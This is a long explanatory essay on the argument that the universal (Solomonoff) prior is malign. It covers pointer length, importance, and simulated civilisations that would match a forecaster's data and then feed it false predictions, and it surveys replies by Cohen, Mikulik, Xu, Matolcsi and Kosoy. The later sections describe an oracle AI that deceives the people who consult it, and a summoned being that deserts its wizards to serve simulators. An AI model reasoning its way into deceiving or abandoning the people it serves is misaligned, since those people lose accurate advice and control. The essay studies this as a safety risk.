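Few places can have short pointers. At most 2^20 places, or about a million, can have pointers of 20 bits or fewer, which is about one in 10^18 if there are 10^24 places. A camera in an ordinary spot is therefore unlikely to have a short pointer by luck. The pointer could use a nearby landmark, but one that begins "next to the largest black hole" has to define a black hole first. A description such as "the camera on which the most money depends" may or may not be shorter.

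The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out another exception. A program could reuse the bits that encode its physical laws as the coordinates of a place. Even if those coordinates were thousands of digits long, the pointer would need only a short instruction to reuse them. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the world and the pointer are always cleanly separate within a program. The sum of conditional complexities still holds, provided that the pointer has access to the code for the laws, but counting places no longer gives the pointer's length.

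### Applying the prior to one's own place

Some theorists have applied this reasoning to people as well as cameras, in an approach called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Wei Dai first proposed the approach on a mailing list about the idea that everything possible exists, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Dai later abandoned it for updateless decision theory, his own account of rational choice.

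Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, weights each observer-moment, a stretch of someone's experience too short to contain any noticeable change, by its probability under the universal prior. On this view, people should expect to find themselves in observer-moments with high weight. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer.

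Under this view, two copies of a person in equally accessible places have pointers of about the same length, so together they have twice the weight of one. This matches the common intuition that someone who wakes after being copied should think they are equally likely to be either copy. The view also gives probabilities in an infinite universe.

Christiano used UDASSA to address a puzzle about simulated minds. A computer two atoms thick simulates a person, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If the split creates a second person, it is hard to say when, especially if the two layers could already run independently. Christiano argued that under UDASSA the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one from the start, because a separate pointer leads to each layer. After the split, one pointer leads to each computer, so the total weight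 is unchanged.

The drawback of this answer is that thicker wires make a simulated person count for more. Moving a person from the thick computer to a thin one would halve their weight, and so would letting a coin flip decide whether the simulation shuts down. Dai asked whether the person would really be indifferent between the two. They would not feel the move.

The result also depends on the kind of pointer. A pointer that lists coordinates can lead to either layer. A different pointer could locate the computer once and then follow it as a single object, so losing a layer would hardly change the pointer's length. Splitting the computer would still add one bit, because the program would have to specify which half to follow.

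### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith's main complaint is that nobody knows which extraction program (the pointer and output rule together) is shortest. He imagines ten identical people in a row of rooms. The room numbers are successive primes from left to right, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. The person easiest to pick out by room number may be the hardest to pick out by hat, and the shortest program might use neither. Anyone who says that thicker computers count for more is guessing that the shortest program samples something like atoms or points in space, rather than computers or people.

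The effect of copies depends on the same guess. If a program picks a random point in space, adding a copy of someone increases n and leaves N almost unchanged, so the copies gain weight. If it picks a random observer and all the observers are copies of one person, adding a copy increases n and N equally, so n/N stays at 1 and the copies gain no weight.

Carlsmith also finds it hard to believe that the length of a pointer has any bearing on who one is likely to be. Suppose a person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other time, and the pointer uses the room number in binary. On the machine he considers, each extra symbol divides the weight by three, so the person should be 75% confident of being in room 1. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of $5, but a person who accepts it both times loses $40. Carlsmith grants that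 the shortest program is unlikely to use room numbers, though he expects whatever it uses instead to give some people more weight in the same way.

Someone who doesn't know the shortest program could treat the ten people as equally likely, and Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. But it doesn't help with infinitely many people, or with comparing worlds with different numbers of people. He concludes that using UDASSA in such cases amounts to guessing the probabilities the prior would give.

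Carlsmith also asks why he is not a quark, or something else that is easier to specify in the language of physics than an observer. A program that samples points in space would nearly always print the contents of some random region, and hardly ever one person's experience. A program that picks out observers has to define an observer, which seems to require a long description. Finney had noticed a similar problem, that his own view seems to imply one might be a table or the number 3. He replied that people should compare themselves only with things of similar nature and complexity. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion by assuming that one is an observer, without explaining why. Carlsmith acknowledges that other theories of self-location also assume this.

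The objection is weaker when someone uses the universal prior only to predict a camera's output. The recorded data already rule out every program that prints the history of a quark instead, so nobody has to explain why the stream comes from a camera. But the intended generator still needs code to get from particles to pixels, which lengthens it by an unknown number of bits.

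## Whether importance narrows the hypotheses

A pointer that locates a camera by star, planet, list position and starting time takes about 143 bits, using the figures above. A description such as "a stream on which someone stakes a great deal" might locate the camera in fewer bits, because it rules out nearly every other stream in the simulated universe. But the program must also contain instructions for recognising such a stream, which add to its length.

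### What importance measures

Suppose a forecaster predicts a data stream with the universal prior and acts on the predictions. The stream's importance to some person A is the most that A could gain from a change in those predictions:

importance to A = V(best) - V(default),

where V(default) is the value A expects if the forecaster predicts without interference, and V(best) is the value A expects if the forecaster makes whichever predictions suit A best. If a false prediction would lead the forecaster to sell A a company for a billion dollars less than it is worth, the stream's importance to A is at least a billion dollars. A stream counts as important if its importance to at least one person exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer important streams.

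Importance differs from usefulness, which is what the forecaster gains by predicting correctly. Suppose a museum has two doors and one guard. Each night it predicts the next bit of a random stream and posts the guard at the first door for a 0 and at the second for a 1. The museum gains nothing from predicting correctly, but a burglar who could choose the prediction would gain a great deal, because he would know which door was unguarded.

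A string's simplicity depends only on the string and the machine used to describe it, while its importance depends on what people do with it. If a camera that guides trades and a camera facing a hedge have recorded exactly the same bits, the prior makes the same predictions for both. Importance also differs from how common a stream is and how much it interests people. A dial tone occurs on millions of telephone lines, but hardly anyone would gain by changing a prediction about it. Many people would rather watch an eclipse than a voltage reading from a power station, but more may depend on a prediction of the voltage.

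### The saving and the cost

Suppose a program could read N equally accessible streams from a simulated universe, and a fraction f of them are important. Selecting one stream from all N takes log₂ N bits. Selecting one from the important streams takes log₂(fN) bits, so the restriction saves

log₂ N - log₂(fN) = log₂(1/f).

If the instructions for recognising an important stream take c bits, the net saving is log₂(1/f) - c bits. Importance narrows the hypotheses only if this is positive.

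For example, suppose one stream in a quadrillion is important, so f is 10^(-15) and the restriction saves about 50 bits. If c is 30, the net saving is about 20 bits, and the weight of a program for an important stream rises by a factor of about 930,000. If c is 100, the program that uses importance is about 50 bits longer than the one that lists coordinates. The prior still includes the coordinate program, so the stream loses no weight, but the longer program adds almost none.

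| Fraction of streams that are important | Bits saved | Net saving if c = 30 | Net saving if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(-9) | 29.9 | -0.1 | -70.1 |
| 10^(-15) | 49.8 | 19.8 | -50.2 |
| 10^(-30) | 99.7 | 69.7 | -0.3 |

Nobody has measured f. Christiano used one in a quadrillion as an illustration. That number would result if, for example, one planet in a billion had inhabitants who make predictions, and one stream in a million on such a planet guided a major decision.

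The value of f also depends on which ways of reading bits from a simulated universe one counts. Besides choosing a camera and decoding its sensor, there are many others, and most of them produce noise, so counting them all makes f much smaller than it would be among cameras alone. A program that finds a forecaster and copies the string the forecaster is predicting may also skip part of the output rule, because the forecaster has already converted the camera's signal into bits. The restriction could then save far more than 50 bits.

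The calculation works even if some streams are more accessible than others. A program can choose pointers and output rules at random according to their weights, test each resulting stream for importance, and repeat until one passes. If important streams have a share f of the total weight, this multiplies the weight of each by 1/f, before counting the c bits that the test adds to the program. The time spent on failed attempts does not affect the weight. Measuring f by weight rather than by number of streams matters if important streams tend to have short pointers. If they already had half the weight, restricting the search to them would save only one bit.

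A program can also avoid choosing a threshold by weighting streams in proportion to their importance. A stream a thousand times as important as the average then gains about ten bits, before subtracting the length of the instructions. But the program has to measure how important each stream is, rather than only detect whether it is important.

A narrower property does not always need a longer description. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who disputes Christiano's conclusion, observes in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* that a program to find primes is probably simpler than one to find numbers with fewer than six factors, although every prime has fewer than six. Even when the narrower property does need a longer description, it can save more bits overall. A crude test for "something that processes information" might take 20 bits and leave one stream in a billion,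 for a net saving of about 10 bits. A more exact test that takes 30 bits and leaves one in a quadrillion would save about 20.

### The prior does not count its own users

Anyone who consults the universal prior knows that someone is using it to make a prediction. The formula for M does not include this knowledge, though it may seem that it should narrow the hypotheses without adding to their description length. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) attributes this to the prior not being a theory of reasoners who are part of the world they predict. The prior has no built-in preference for data that some agent is trying to predict. Wyeth thinks this gives some support to Christiano's argument, though he has many reservations about it.

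In this debate, the anthropic update means restricting attention to strings that someone is predicting with the universal prior to make an important decision. A designer could build the update into a new prior, which would give important streams the extra factor of 1/f without a penalty for c, but this would not be the universal prior. When Cohen discussed a version with the update programmed in, Christiano replied that his original claim concerned only the universal prior. Within that prior, some program has to supply the update, and the program's length determines its weight.

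The restriction excludes every stream if nobody in any simulated universe relies on the universal prior. Vladimir Mikulik, who restated Christiano's argument in a 2018 essay, doubted that many people would use the prior in its exact form and acknowledged that the argument depends on someone doing so.

### The exchange with a commenter

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of essays on Christiano's argument and its variations, dates Mikulik's essay to July 2018. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter objected that an agent who wanted to mislead someone about a string S would take more bits to describe than S. A program would have to specify both an agent capable of planning the deception and S as the target, and specifying the target alone would take about as many bits as S.

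Christiano replied that the program can simulate a universe in which life arises and spreads, so it doesn't have to specify the agent. The intended generator already has to include such a universe. The commenter agreed that this greatly reduced the extra description length. Christiano added that the agents would choose their target from the strings they wanted to influence. If only one string in a quadrillion was worth influencing, finding the target would take about 50 fewer bits.

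The commenter did not understand this last point. Mikulik gave a similar reply to the objection, arguing that an agent that searched every universe could narrow its options to the few strings that people use for pivotal decisions, and that picking one of those would take few bits. The commenter replied that this required some strings to be far more useful to predict than their complexity would suggest, and doubted that such strings exist. If predicting a string S is commonly useful, there should be a simple reason, and that reason should give a short program for S that contains no agents.

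A description that identifies a string also provides a way to compute it if a program can check the description in a simulation. For example, "the combination of the safe at 12 Mill Lane" identifies one combination, but someone who knows only that phrase cannot open the safe. A program that simulates the universe containing the safe can run the simulation until someone sets the lock, then read the combination from it. The simulation can take any amount of time because the universal prior does not penalize running time. The program still needs extra bits to choose between several matches and to specify any random events that affect the result.

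The commenter's inference therefore works if a program can recognise why S is useful, but that doesn't show that the resulting program is short. Christiano asked the commenter how many bits it would take to say that people's predictions about S, made with a particular universal prior, are very important. He thought it would probably take fewer bits to specify some feature of a simulated universe that living things could control, though he said he might be wrong.

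### Why the description cannot spell out the prior

Christiano also said that a program would have to identify the prior by reference, as the prior that people in the simulated world actually use. A program that spelled out the prior would have to specify a particular universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight, so different forecasters may well choose different machines.

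Suppose the description of one forecaster's machine takes 200 bits, four times the 50 bits saved in the earlier example. Including it would narrow the search further by excluding forecasters who use other machines. If one forecaster in a million uses the specified machine, this saves another 20 bits, so that part of the description still adds a net 180 bits. The saving would offset all 200 bits only if one forecaster in 2^200 used the machine.

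A reference avoids both effects by having the program look for someone predicting with a universal prior, whatever machine that person has chosen. The program still has to recognise when a physical process in the simulation amounts to using such a prior. The process might be a computer running an approximation or a person reasoning about the prior on paper, and the same short description has to cover both. A description that covered only the computer might be shorter, but it would miss the person.

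### Rare streams and rare processes

The commenter then gave another argument for the importance of simple processes. Any string that is important to predict must come from a simple process, the commenter said, because processes that take many bits to specify are correspondingly rare and predicting them is less useful. The commenter did not consider importance itself a simple property that helped to narrow down S.

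This argument works only if complex processes are rare in the world, because people have more occasions to use predictions about common events. The bit count supports only the claim that any single complex process has a low prior weight. Something with a low prior weight can still occur billions of times, as the *E. coli* genome does.

"Useful" could instead mean useful on average across all possible worlds, with each world weighted by the prior. A complex process then counts for less because its stakes are multiplied by a small weight, but large enough stakes can make up for this. For example, a process that needs 20 more bits than another has about a millionth of the other's weight, so it contributes as much to the average if a million times as much depends on it. The argument works only if stakes rarely grow as fast as weights shrink, and the commenter gave no reason to expect that.

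Christiano replied that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. His saving of 50 bits also depends on rarity, but it requires only that few of the streams a program could read matter much to anyone. The unimportant streams may be as complex as the important ones, or more so.

The reply poses a dilemma for the commenter. If importance makes the robot's camera shorter to describe than its neighbours, then importance does help to narrow down the stream, which the commenter denied. Otherwise, the robot's camera takes about as many bits to describe as the others, and an important stream does not have to be unusually simple.

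A short description of "important" would make every important stream somewhat easier to describe, but it wouldn't make any particular one as simple as the first. The commenter could still make the weaker claim that at least one important stream is simple, because "the first important stream in the simulation" would also have a short description. However, the camera's stream may be the billionth, and giving its number takes another 30 bits.

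Both sides nevertheless accepted that a generic simulation with a short description could produce agents. Christiano also granted that important things are simple in some sense, and thought the disagreement might be only about how simple. He thought everything depended on additive constants, particularly the length of the shortest description that picks out important strings. Neither he nor the commenter estimated how many bits that would take. The commenter ended by saying that Christiano's point was now clear, but didn't say whether it was right.

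### A key, pi, a price and a camera

Suppose a 256-bit key, generated from quantum noise, protects a large fortune. A thief who predicted the key could take the money, and an accomplice would gain by steering the thief's prediction towards it. The key is therefore both useful to predict and important, but it almost certainly has no description much shorter than 256 bits. Simulating the universe would not shorten the description, because the program must still supply the outcomes of the quantum measurements or specify the branch in which they occurred.

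The owner made the key complex because so much depended on it, and took care to avoid one with a short description. If the key had come from a known program seeded only with the date and time, to the second, an attacker who knew the century would need about 32 bits to identify the seed. Any particular key also occurs rarely, perhaps only once, but one correct prediction would be enough to empty the account. Importance tends to produce complexity here, so important strings need not come from simple processes.

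The digits of pi are at the other extreme. A short program produces all of them, and they appear in many calculations. Few people would ordinarily gain by changing a prediction of the next digit, because anyone can check it. If a casino began settling large bets with successive digits, and gamblers predicted them with the universal prior instead of calculating them, the digits would become important, but their description length would stay the same.

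Describing a stream by its importance can help only when the usual way of finding the stream takes a long description, so it would do little for pi. Importance saves bits by replacing part of a pointer to a place in a universe, and an ordinary program for pi has no such pointer. If that program takes 100 bits, a program that simulates a universe, finds a casino and copies its digits would have to fit all of those instructions into fewer than 100 bits to get more weight.

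A market price gives the commenter's view more support. Thousands of traders may act on a single price, and their computers store copies of it because it matters to them. A million equally accessible copies in the same form make the price as easy to find as if its pointer were 20 bits shorter, without any program needing to test for importance.

The price is still complex despite the copies, because its movements depend on news, mistakes and decisions by many people, and a program has to reproduce all of them. Traders also have a reason to exploit any simple pattern they find, which tends to remove it. Importance may therefore shorten the pointer to a price while making changes in the price harder to predict.

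The robot's camera has no such copies. Suppose an identical camera a metre away films the same street, but nobody acts on its output. Each camera has a coordinate pointer of about 143 bits. If f is 10^(-15) and the test for importance takes 30 bits, the robot's camera can also be described in terms of importance in about 123 bits, while the other camera still needs 143. If the test takes 100 bits, the description in terms of importance takes about 193 bits, so the coordinate pointer is the shorter description for both cameras.

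Christiano's remark that the robot's camera is no simpler than other places is therefore true of the camera's coordinates but may be false of its shortest description. His comparison shows, as he intended, that importance does not depend on physical simplicity. The length of the test determines whether importance makes the camera simpler in the sense relevant to the prior.

### How many bits "important" might take

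A short English phrase can require a long program. If a language has 1,024 words, choosing each word takes ten bits, so a three-word definition of importance would take 30 bits and a ten-word definition would take 100. These totals don't include the bits needed to define the words. A program that works with particles or cells would need those definitions, because it has no built-in instruction for "person", "prediction" or "gain".

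A program can't avoid these concepts just by testing how much each stream affects the future. It could run the simulation once as it is and once with a different prediction, then compare the results. But in a chaotic world, moving a single atom may eventually change the weather everywhere, so almost any interference would have large effects. To find the changes that matter to someone, the program needs some way to identify what that person wants, or a simpler measurement that happens to give nearly the same answer.

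Cohen thinks a fairly short description probably exists because importance to decision-makers is a relatively simple concept, though he does not know how to encode it. The examples above use 30 bits, his point estimate for the length of a program that applies the anthropic update directly, and 100 bits, the upper end of his range. Both are rough guesses, as he had no program to measure.

Christiano doubts that importance would be among the easiest properties to specify. In his exchange with Cohen, he suggested that it would be simpler for a program to look for the most frequent sequence or read data from the highest-energy experiments. Energy may already appear in the simulated laws of physics, and counting repeated patterns does not require a concept of a person. Neither property would normally lead to the robot's camera, but either could if agents put a copy of the camera's data where such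 a program would look. Agents who wanted to influence predictions could choose the important data themselves, so the program would not need to define importance.

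## Agents inside simple programs who choose what is important

Christiano described such agents in his 2016 essay. He imagined people who build a camera in 2020, update the universal prior on its recordings and use the predictions to make economically significant decisions. His argument that agents in simulated universes would probably control those predictions has five premises:

1. Some universes rich enough for life have very short programs.
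2. Life arises in some of these universes and spreads until it controls much of what happens there.
3. Some of its descendants care about other universes and want to influence them.
4. These descendants find places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision.
5. They make their own universe output a mixture of the strings that people are predicting in those places, with larger shares for more important strings.

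Christiano concluded that when someone uses the prior for a meaningful decision, programs containing such agents probably have more weight than any other part of it, "perhaps by far".

Whether living agents become interested in the prior depends on what they learn. Christiano thinks that humans will probably understand their own physics and starting conditions completely within a billion years, and that many other civilisations would do the same. If the agents find that their universe has a short program, they will realise that their behaviour affects the universal prior. They could then influence decisions in universes they have no other way to reach.

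Christiano doesn't claim to know what such a civilisation would do, but he thinks it is easier to set a lower limit on how likely it is to do a given thing. If a civilisation has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible probability that it will. Even if only one in a thousand made the attempt, this would reduce the agents' weight in the prior by only about ten bits.

The agents first have to match the forecaster's data, because one wrong bit would rule out their program. Christiano calls this getting a foot in the door. When they want to change a decision, they output a false bit, giving up some of their weight in exchange for influence. He expects some agents to predict honestly forever.

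Christiano later called his essay pretty unclear, and others have had trouble with it. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the argument had never made sense.

### How agents replace a definition of importance

The agents can work out which predictions matter to them, so the program that simulates them doesn't need to include a test for importance. They may study other civilisations for billions of years without making the program longer.

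Mark Xu uses similar reasoning in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, his 2020 exposition of the argument, to answer an objection about deception. A program that predicts correctly and later switches to false predictions seems to need extra code for the switch, so a program without the switch should outweigh it. Xu replies that the agents inside the program adopt the plan to deceive because it serves their goals, so the program doesn't have to contain the plan. Deception still adds some bits, because not every civilisation would adopt the plan, but the number of bits depends on how likely civilisations are to adopt it, not on the length of the plan's description.

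Each target also takes some bits. A deterministic program prints only one stream, so the agents need a way to cover many targets. If random bits from the program's input reach their universe, they can use 20 of those bits to choose among about a million strings, and each string then gets a millionth of the program's weight. They can also write different strings in different places, for programs with different pointers to read. If they divide the weight equally among n predictions, each one costs

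log₂ n bits.

Picking out one of n predictions takes log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for a million predictions and 30 for a billion. Specifying the camera by its coordinates took about 143 bits. The log₂ n bits don't include specifying the agents' universe or the place where the program reads their output, and they don't account for the chance that the agents make the attempt. Christiano told Cohen that estimating n directly is easier than taking the total bits needed to specify a camera and subtracting the reduction due to importance, because both of those numbers are much larger than log₂ n.

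The agents can give some strings more weight than others. Specifying a string with a share s of the mixture takes log₂(1/s) bits, so a prediction that decides a war might get a thousandth of the weight and take about 10 bits, while one that decides a small trade might get a trillionth and take about 40.

The shares reflect importance to the agents, so a decision that is very important to the forecaster may get a small share. Xu also suggests that some agents might enjoy predicting well. They could put effort into streams that nobody has a reason to manipulate, so agents may work on a stream even if it isn't important.

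Choosing fewer targets increases the agents' influence only if they have a particular advantage over the forecasters they choose. If they chose one target in 128, each would take seven fewer bits to specify, but Cohen pointed out that any given forecaster would then have about a 99% chance of not being chosen. If agents in different universes chose different targets, about 1% of them would choose that forecaster, and requiring the agents to be among that 1% adds the seven bits back.

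### Forecasters whose machine favours the agents

Forecasters may use different universal machines, which gives the agents an advantage. The agents' universe may take 100 bits to describe on one machine and 600 on another. Its weight is 2^500 times as great on the first machine, so the agents have far more influence over forecasters who use that one and lose almost nothing by ignoring the others.

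Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a machine that strongly favours a given civilisation's universe. Agents who choose only those universes can give each one a million to a billion times as much weight, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Xu also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, so choosing only important decisions saves another ten bits. No data support either guess, and Xu admits to being unsure about the first.

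The Game of Life shows how much the language can matter. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. The shortest and longest versions differ by 720 bits. Agents in a Game of Life universe would therefore concentrate on forecasters whose machine resembles the six-byte language.

Christiano developed this idea in a story he wrote in reply to Cohen. In the story, a civilisation discovers that its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine with 22 states. It has simulated a vast number of other civilisations and found that perhaps one in a million uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. Its philosophers see no deep meaning in such machines and regard them as a product of how computer science develops. The discovery therefore suggests that their universe may exist in the reasoning of someone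 who uses such a prior. They also learn from it which forecasters they could influence most easily.

Nothing comparable shortens the description of the intended generator. The length of its laws depends on the forecaster's machine, and a forecaster who chose that machine for other reasons has no grounds to expect the laws to be unusually short.

Xu suggests that the forecaster could defend itself by letting very precise historical data determine the choice of machine. To predict the choice, a civilisation would need to simulate that history exactly, and without the simulation it could not tell that this forecaster was a good target. Xu warns that the simulation might be easy in some universes, and that civilisations might coordinate. Whichever machine is chosen, some civilisation's universe may have a short description on it. If the civilisations had all agreed to target the forecaster, that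 one would have the advantage without having predicted the choice.

One reviewer of Xu's essay makes a more basic complaint, that verbal arguments can't show whether there are enough agents for all the forecasters who use the prior. Someone would have to estimate how many universes with agents have programs below a given length, and how many forecasters use the prior in universes with programs below another length. None of the objections Xu considers addresses this, and the reviewer would welcome even rough numbers.

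### Mikulik's weaker version

Mikulik's 2018 essay reduces the argument to the premise that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the string's intended generator. It concludes that the program with the reasoner then supplies most of the string's weight. Mikulik also counts approximations, such as a low-fidelity simulation of the universe, as intended generators. His contrast is roughly between programs that contain reasoners who try to influence the prior and programs that don't.

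Christiano's conclusion applies to any meaningful decision, while Mikulik's applies only to some strings, and Mikulik doubted that the effect extends to most of them. He didn't think agents quite dominate the prior, but he found it worrying that they could affect it at all. His premise also doesn't require the reasoner to evolve in a simulated universe, since a program could specify the reasoner directly.

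Mikulik's general argument for the premise starts with a string that has a very long ordinary description. Suppose the true continuation of a camera's stream takes 1,500 bits to describe with the intended generator, and a false continuation would take 10,000 bits without a reasoner. If a 2,000-bit program contains a reasoner who wants people to expect the false continuation, it raises that continuation's probability by a factor of about 2^8,000. The premise is therefore true in this example, but the true continuation is still favoured by a factor of 2^500, so the forecaster would not be misled. To mislead the forecaster, the program containing the reasoner would have to fit into about 1,500 bits.

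Mikulik thought Christiano's evolved agents might come close to meeting this stricter condition. A program that simulates their universe and reads out a string does much the same thing as the intended generator, so the two may have similar lengths. Xu likewise describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all agents. One suitable universe would be enough, provided that its program is simple compared with others that predict equally well.

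Some agents might promote the true continuation, but Mikulik didn't know whether they would outweigh those who promoted a false one. Even if they did, the forecaster would be right only because a correct prediction suited the agents.

### Whether the agents would make the attempt

Simulating other universes takes computation that the agents could use for other things they value. One commenter suggested they might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves. Xu replies that the computation needed is roughly fixed, while the possible gains come from many universes. Some civilisations would also have far more computing power than others. Christiano thinks it matters little if most cannot spare the computation, because if 90% gave up for this reason, the rest would lose only about three bits.

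Christiano took more seriously the difficulty that the agents may need a great deal of computation to predict a camera's data well, if doing so requires an exact simulation of its history. He accepted that the prior might in that case be harmless once someone had updated it on real data. But a forecaster who can only reason about the prior might still be vulnerable, because that forecaster cannot check a simulation's historical accuracy any better than the agents can.

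The agents could reduce what they expect to give up by making the attempt with a probability of 1%, which uses about seven bits. Cohen objected that this reduces the expected benefit by the same factor. Someone who finds a $100 pair of shoes too expensive can buy them with a probability of 1%, but then has only a 1% chance of getting the shoes.

Christiano replied that influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. Suppose the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended generator, or 99.9% of the total. If they acted in only half of the cases, they would still have 500 times its weight, or 99.8%. If they acted in 1% of cases, they would have ten times its weight, or about 91%. But the reply depends on a large initial advantage. If the agents started with only twice the generator's weight, they would have a 67% share, and acting in 1% of cases would reduce it to about 2%.

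The agents have no motive to influence the prior if nobody bases decisions on it. Mikulik acknowledged this, but supposed that some civilisations might try to do so by mistake. Xu describes how the danger could disappear if every civilisation recognised it and avoided the prior, since there would then be no decisions to influence. But a civilisation with enormous computing power might start to rely on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of the idea, before anyone noticed the danger.

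#### Agents with opposed aims

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with description length that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful rivals could each act with 1% probability, and each would expect about a hundredth of the gains. That requires cooperation between civilisations that can't communicate. Christiano expects such agreements but acknowledges that his is a minority view.

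Even if the agents' efforts cancel out, they do not restore the intended prediction. If half the weight belongs to agents who output a 0 and half to agents who output a 1, the forecaster gives each value a probability of 50%, whatever the camera is about to record.

Christiano also argued that competition among agents cannot protect the prior from their influence. If few agents are influencing it, a newcomer can gain a great deal, so more will join. They stop joining only when there are so many that joining is no longer worthwhile, and by then agents have most of the prior's weight.

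Christiano's argument from competition works only if the agents already have enough weight or enough to gain. Suppose control of a prediction is worth V in total, trying to gain it uses resources worth c to each civilisation, and each civilisation has the same weight as the intended generator. If k civilisations take part, each gets V/(k+1), so others join until k+1 is about V/c, which leaves the intended generator with a share of about c/V. That share is 0.1% if V is a thousand times c. If V is only one and a half times c, the first civilisation would lose by joining, so none does. If each civilisation had only a millionth of the intended generator's weight, none would join unless V were more than a million times c.

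#### Agents whom nobody simulates

Cohen thought the agents might have a strong reason not to interfere. They might believe that someone is simulating them because their universe's output has matched real data. He compared the planned deception to suicide, since a false bit would end the simulation, and expected far more of the agents to support keeping it going.

Christiano replied that in the case he had in mind, nobody runs the simulation. The forecaster reasons about the prior in the abstract and estimates what its programs would output, much as a mathematician can estimate a sum without adding every term. The agents therefore have no simulation to protect, but they also have a weaker reason to act, because their decision has no causal effect on the forecaster's universe and is at most correlated with what the forecaster concludes about agents like them.

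Whether that correlation is a reason to act is a question in decision theory. The rest of the argument applies only to agents who think it is, so the argument fails if none do. Christiano expected many people to disagree with the argument mainly on this point. He considered the argument most robust when the forecaster simulates the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to influencing the prior. Such a commitment would causally affect the forecaster's conclusions, so even agents who care only about causal effects would have a reason to make it.

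### Whether simplicity is essential to the argument

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, calls the part about Solomonoff induction "not particularly load-bearing". He imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. People deciding whether to go to war with an alien civilisation or accept its demands ask the oracle which choice their president will approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the president would approve of going to war.

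The oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little computation, so other civilisations may have created millions of these simulations for each real decision of this kind. If so, the oracle is probably in one. It concludes that the simulators want to influence real oracles and probably share the aliens' values. So they would show it a president who approves if it recommends accepting the demands and disapproves if it recommends war. The oracle therefore predicts approval for accepting the demands, and the real people who follow its advice give up territory for no good reason.

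This story relies on the number of simulations where Christiano's relies on short programs. Importance still determines which moments the simulators choose to copy. Matolcsi says the universal prior becomes relevant in an infinite universe, where counting doesn't work because there may be infinitely many of both real and simulated moments. Moments then have to be weighted some other way, such as by description length. Simulators who run many simulations in a big universe correspond to simulators in a universe with a short program, who may need only one simulation if its location takes few bits to specify. As far as he can tell, the two arguments are otherwise the same.

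Matolcsi finds it intuitive to give simpler universes more weight, but strange to give more weight to moments that are easier to locate within a universe. A friend of his who accepts the idea joked that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited our souls, because it made our experiences easier to point to. Christiano's agents depend on weighting by ease of location when they put their output where a short program will find it.

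A commenter took the comparison as evidence that the original argument had never depended on reliable calculations, since nobody had made its use of algorithmic information theory rigorous. Matolcsi replied that the ordinary case for being in a simulation is strong, but that he had low confidence in the rest, including the oracle's assumption that most of its simulators want to influence real oracles.

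In his view, the main mistake was asking the oracle for a probability. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for each real one, but a billion times as much depends on the real one as on each simulated one. The oracle is then almost certainly in a simulation, yet the real decision still counts a thousand times as much as all the simulated ones together. Someone who weights outcomes by what is at stake should therefore act as though the decision is real. On this view, people making a decision have reason to disregard the simulators because so much depends on it, which is also why the simulators target it.

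In her review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy also denies that the problem is peculiar to the universal prior, but she thinks simplicity is essential to it. Xu had called the prior strange and suggested that penalising slow programs might help. Kosoy objects that this treats the prior as a distorted model of reasoning. She expects the same problem in any powerful reasoner that favours simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can work out which civilisations exist in other possible universes and what they want. She thinks this could include neural networks and reasoners with a speed penalty.

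She illustrates this with a highly intelligent being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being learns how the world works but cannot explain why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid. It then discovers that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate this world from the being's point of view. Those civilisations would put the simulation in the parts of their universe that are simplest to describe, so that the being would conclude it was in a simulation. The being does conclude this, and sets out to serve the civilisations instead of the wizards.

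The simulation hypothesis has the advantage here because the true hypothesis needs long bridge rules to locate the observer, while the simulators can make theirs short. Kosoy therefore recommends hypotheses that describe the world without singling out an observer. These need no bridge rules, so she thinks the simulators would lose their astronomical advantage but not disappear.

A commenter doubted that any argument about distant civilisations could make a reasoner more than 95% confident. Kosoy answered that people find this hard to imagine because nobody yet knows the theory. They might find the theory more convincing if it could explain the exact value of a physical constant that nothing else explained.

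Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules would take away one of the agents' advantages, but he thought they would still benefit from concentrating on predictions worth influencing. A safeguard that ignores any hypothesis with less than one chance in a billion would work only if the true hypothesis were within about 30 bits of the agents' hypothesis, and he doubted that removing bridge rules would get it that close. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules only the laws of physics would remain to be explained, and she asked what the agents' hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one couldn't. Christiano preferred to evaluate actions by their consequences, as Matolcsi later did. He said the agents' programs might dominate predictions of what he would observe without dominating the things he considered morally valuable.

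## Whether simulated agents can find their targets and reach the output

Even agents with a strong motive have no influence unless they can find the strings that people are predicting and get the program simulating them to print those strings. Cohen doubted that they could control the output, because nothing inside a simulated universe shows what the program prints. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that they could find the right strings, because nobody in a computable universe can run the universal prior or simulate someone who does.

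### Cohen's model of the output

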